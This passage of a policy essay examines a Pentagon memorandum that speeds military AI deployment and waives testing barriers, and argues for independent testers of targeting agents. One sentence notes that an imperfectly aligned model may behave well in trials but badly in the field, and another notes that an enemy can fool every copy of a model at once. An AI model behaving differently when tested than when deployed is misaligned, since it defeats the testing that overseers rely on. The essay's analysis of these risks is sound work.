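- Officials must report monthly on how fast seven leading projects are deploying AI. The projects range from office assistants to agents that help plan and carry out attacks.
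- A "Barrier Removal Board" meets every month and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers".
- New contracts must let the department put AI to "any lawful use".

There is a reasonable case for moving quickly. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* notes that Emil Michael, the department's head of research, maintains that it has used too little AI in the past. If the department waited for perfect alignment, it would never deploy AI at all. Soldiers discover a system's faults by using it, and it is better that they do so in exercises than in a war. Hegseth also ordered continuous field experiments, quick feedback from operators and measures of how much each system helps.

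But Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk, and one answer is unlikely to hold for every use. Somebody can correct an office assistant that misquotes a regulation, but an agent that misidentifies a target may kill people before anyone notices. By treating both alike, the department risks repeating the EPA's mistake of putting car brakes and roof shingles under the same asbestos ban.

Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* argues against the idea of an AI race with China that America must win at all costs. It shows how politicians and lobbyists use that idea to oppose rules for civilian AI companies. Military stakes can therefore raise the apparent cost of a safety rule that has nothing to do with weapons. Chinese officers can also read the memorandum, which gives them a reason besides Trump's rejection of global controls to expect the United States to race.

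### Unreliable weapons

The department already had a policy on weapons that choose and attack targets without further human action. Under the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, such weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They must also pass realistic tests, including against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must approve most new types before development and again before they enter service, although the deputy secretary can waive that review in cases of urgent military need.

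The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and protecting civilians isn't its only purpose. A weapon that behaves unpredictably is also bad for the side that owns it. The US Navy entered the Second World War with a torpedo, the Mark 14, that it had barely tested with live warheads. The torpedo ran too deep and often failed to explode, but the Navy's weapons bureau blamed the crews. Submarines kept attacking with faulty torpedoes until late 1943. More testing before the war would have cost some money and caused some delay, but it would have made the fleet stronger.

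Speed can still be worth some errors. Suppose one unit checks every target and makes 60 attacks a day, of which 98% hit the right target. A second unit lets an AI system decide, and makes 100 attacks a day with 90% accuracy. The faster unit hits about 31 more correct targets and makes about nine more mistakes. It does more good overall as long as a mistake does less than about three and a half times as much harm as a correct hit does good. That may be true when a mistake wastes a missile, but not when it hits friendly troops.

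The calculation assumes that mistakes are random, which is optimistic for AI because every copy of a model, unlike human operators, tends to make the same ones. An enemy who finds a way to fool one copy can fool them all at once. Under the 30-day target, the department would be using models that are also on public sale, so an enemy could practise on them beforehand. The target also leaves little time to find out what a new model gets wrong. And an imperfectly aligned model may behave well in trials but badly in the field.

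Anthropic relied on part of this argument in February 2026. It refused to let the department use its models in fully autonomous weapons, saying frontier AI wasn't yet reliable enough, and the department moved to cut the company off as a supplier.

How much the directive still restrains the department depends partly on the new board. The directive is department policy, not a statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive parts of it. Hegseth also ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memorandum, so the 2023 text may change. The board can't waive the laws of war or other legal duties, and a law passed in December 2023 requires the department to notify Congress if it changes the directive.

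The Drell panel's proposals for nuclear weapons would suit this situation fairly well. The department could give a small group of testers the right to take objections straight to the secretary, and could judge the group by the faults it finds instead of by how quickly a system enters service. The testers wouldn't need to slow down office software. For an agent that helps choose targets, they could compare its errors with those of the people it replaces and let the secretary decide whether the extra speed justified the difference in errors.
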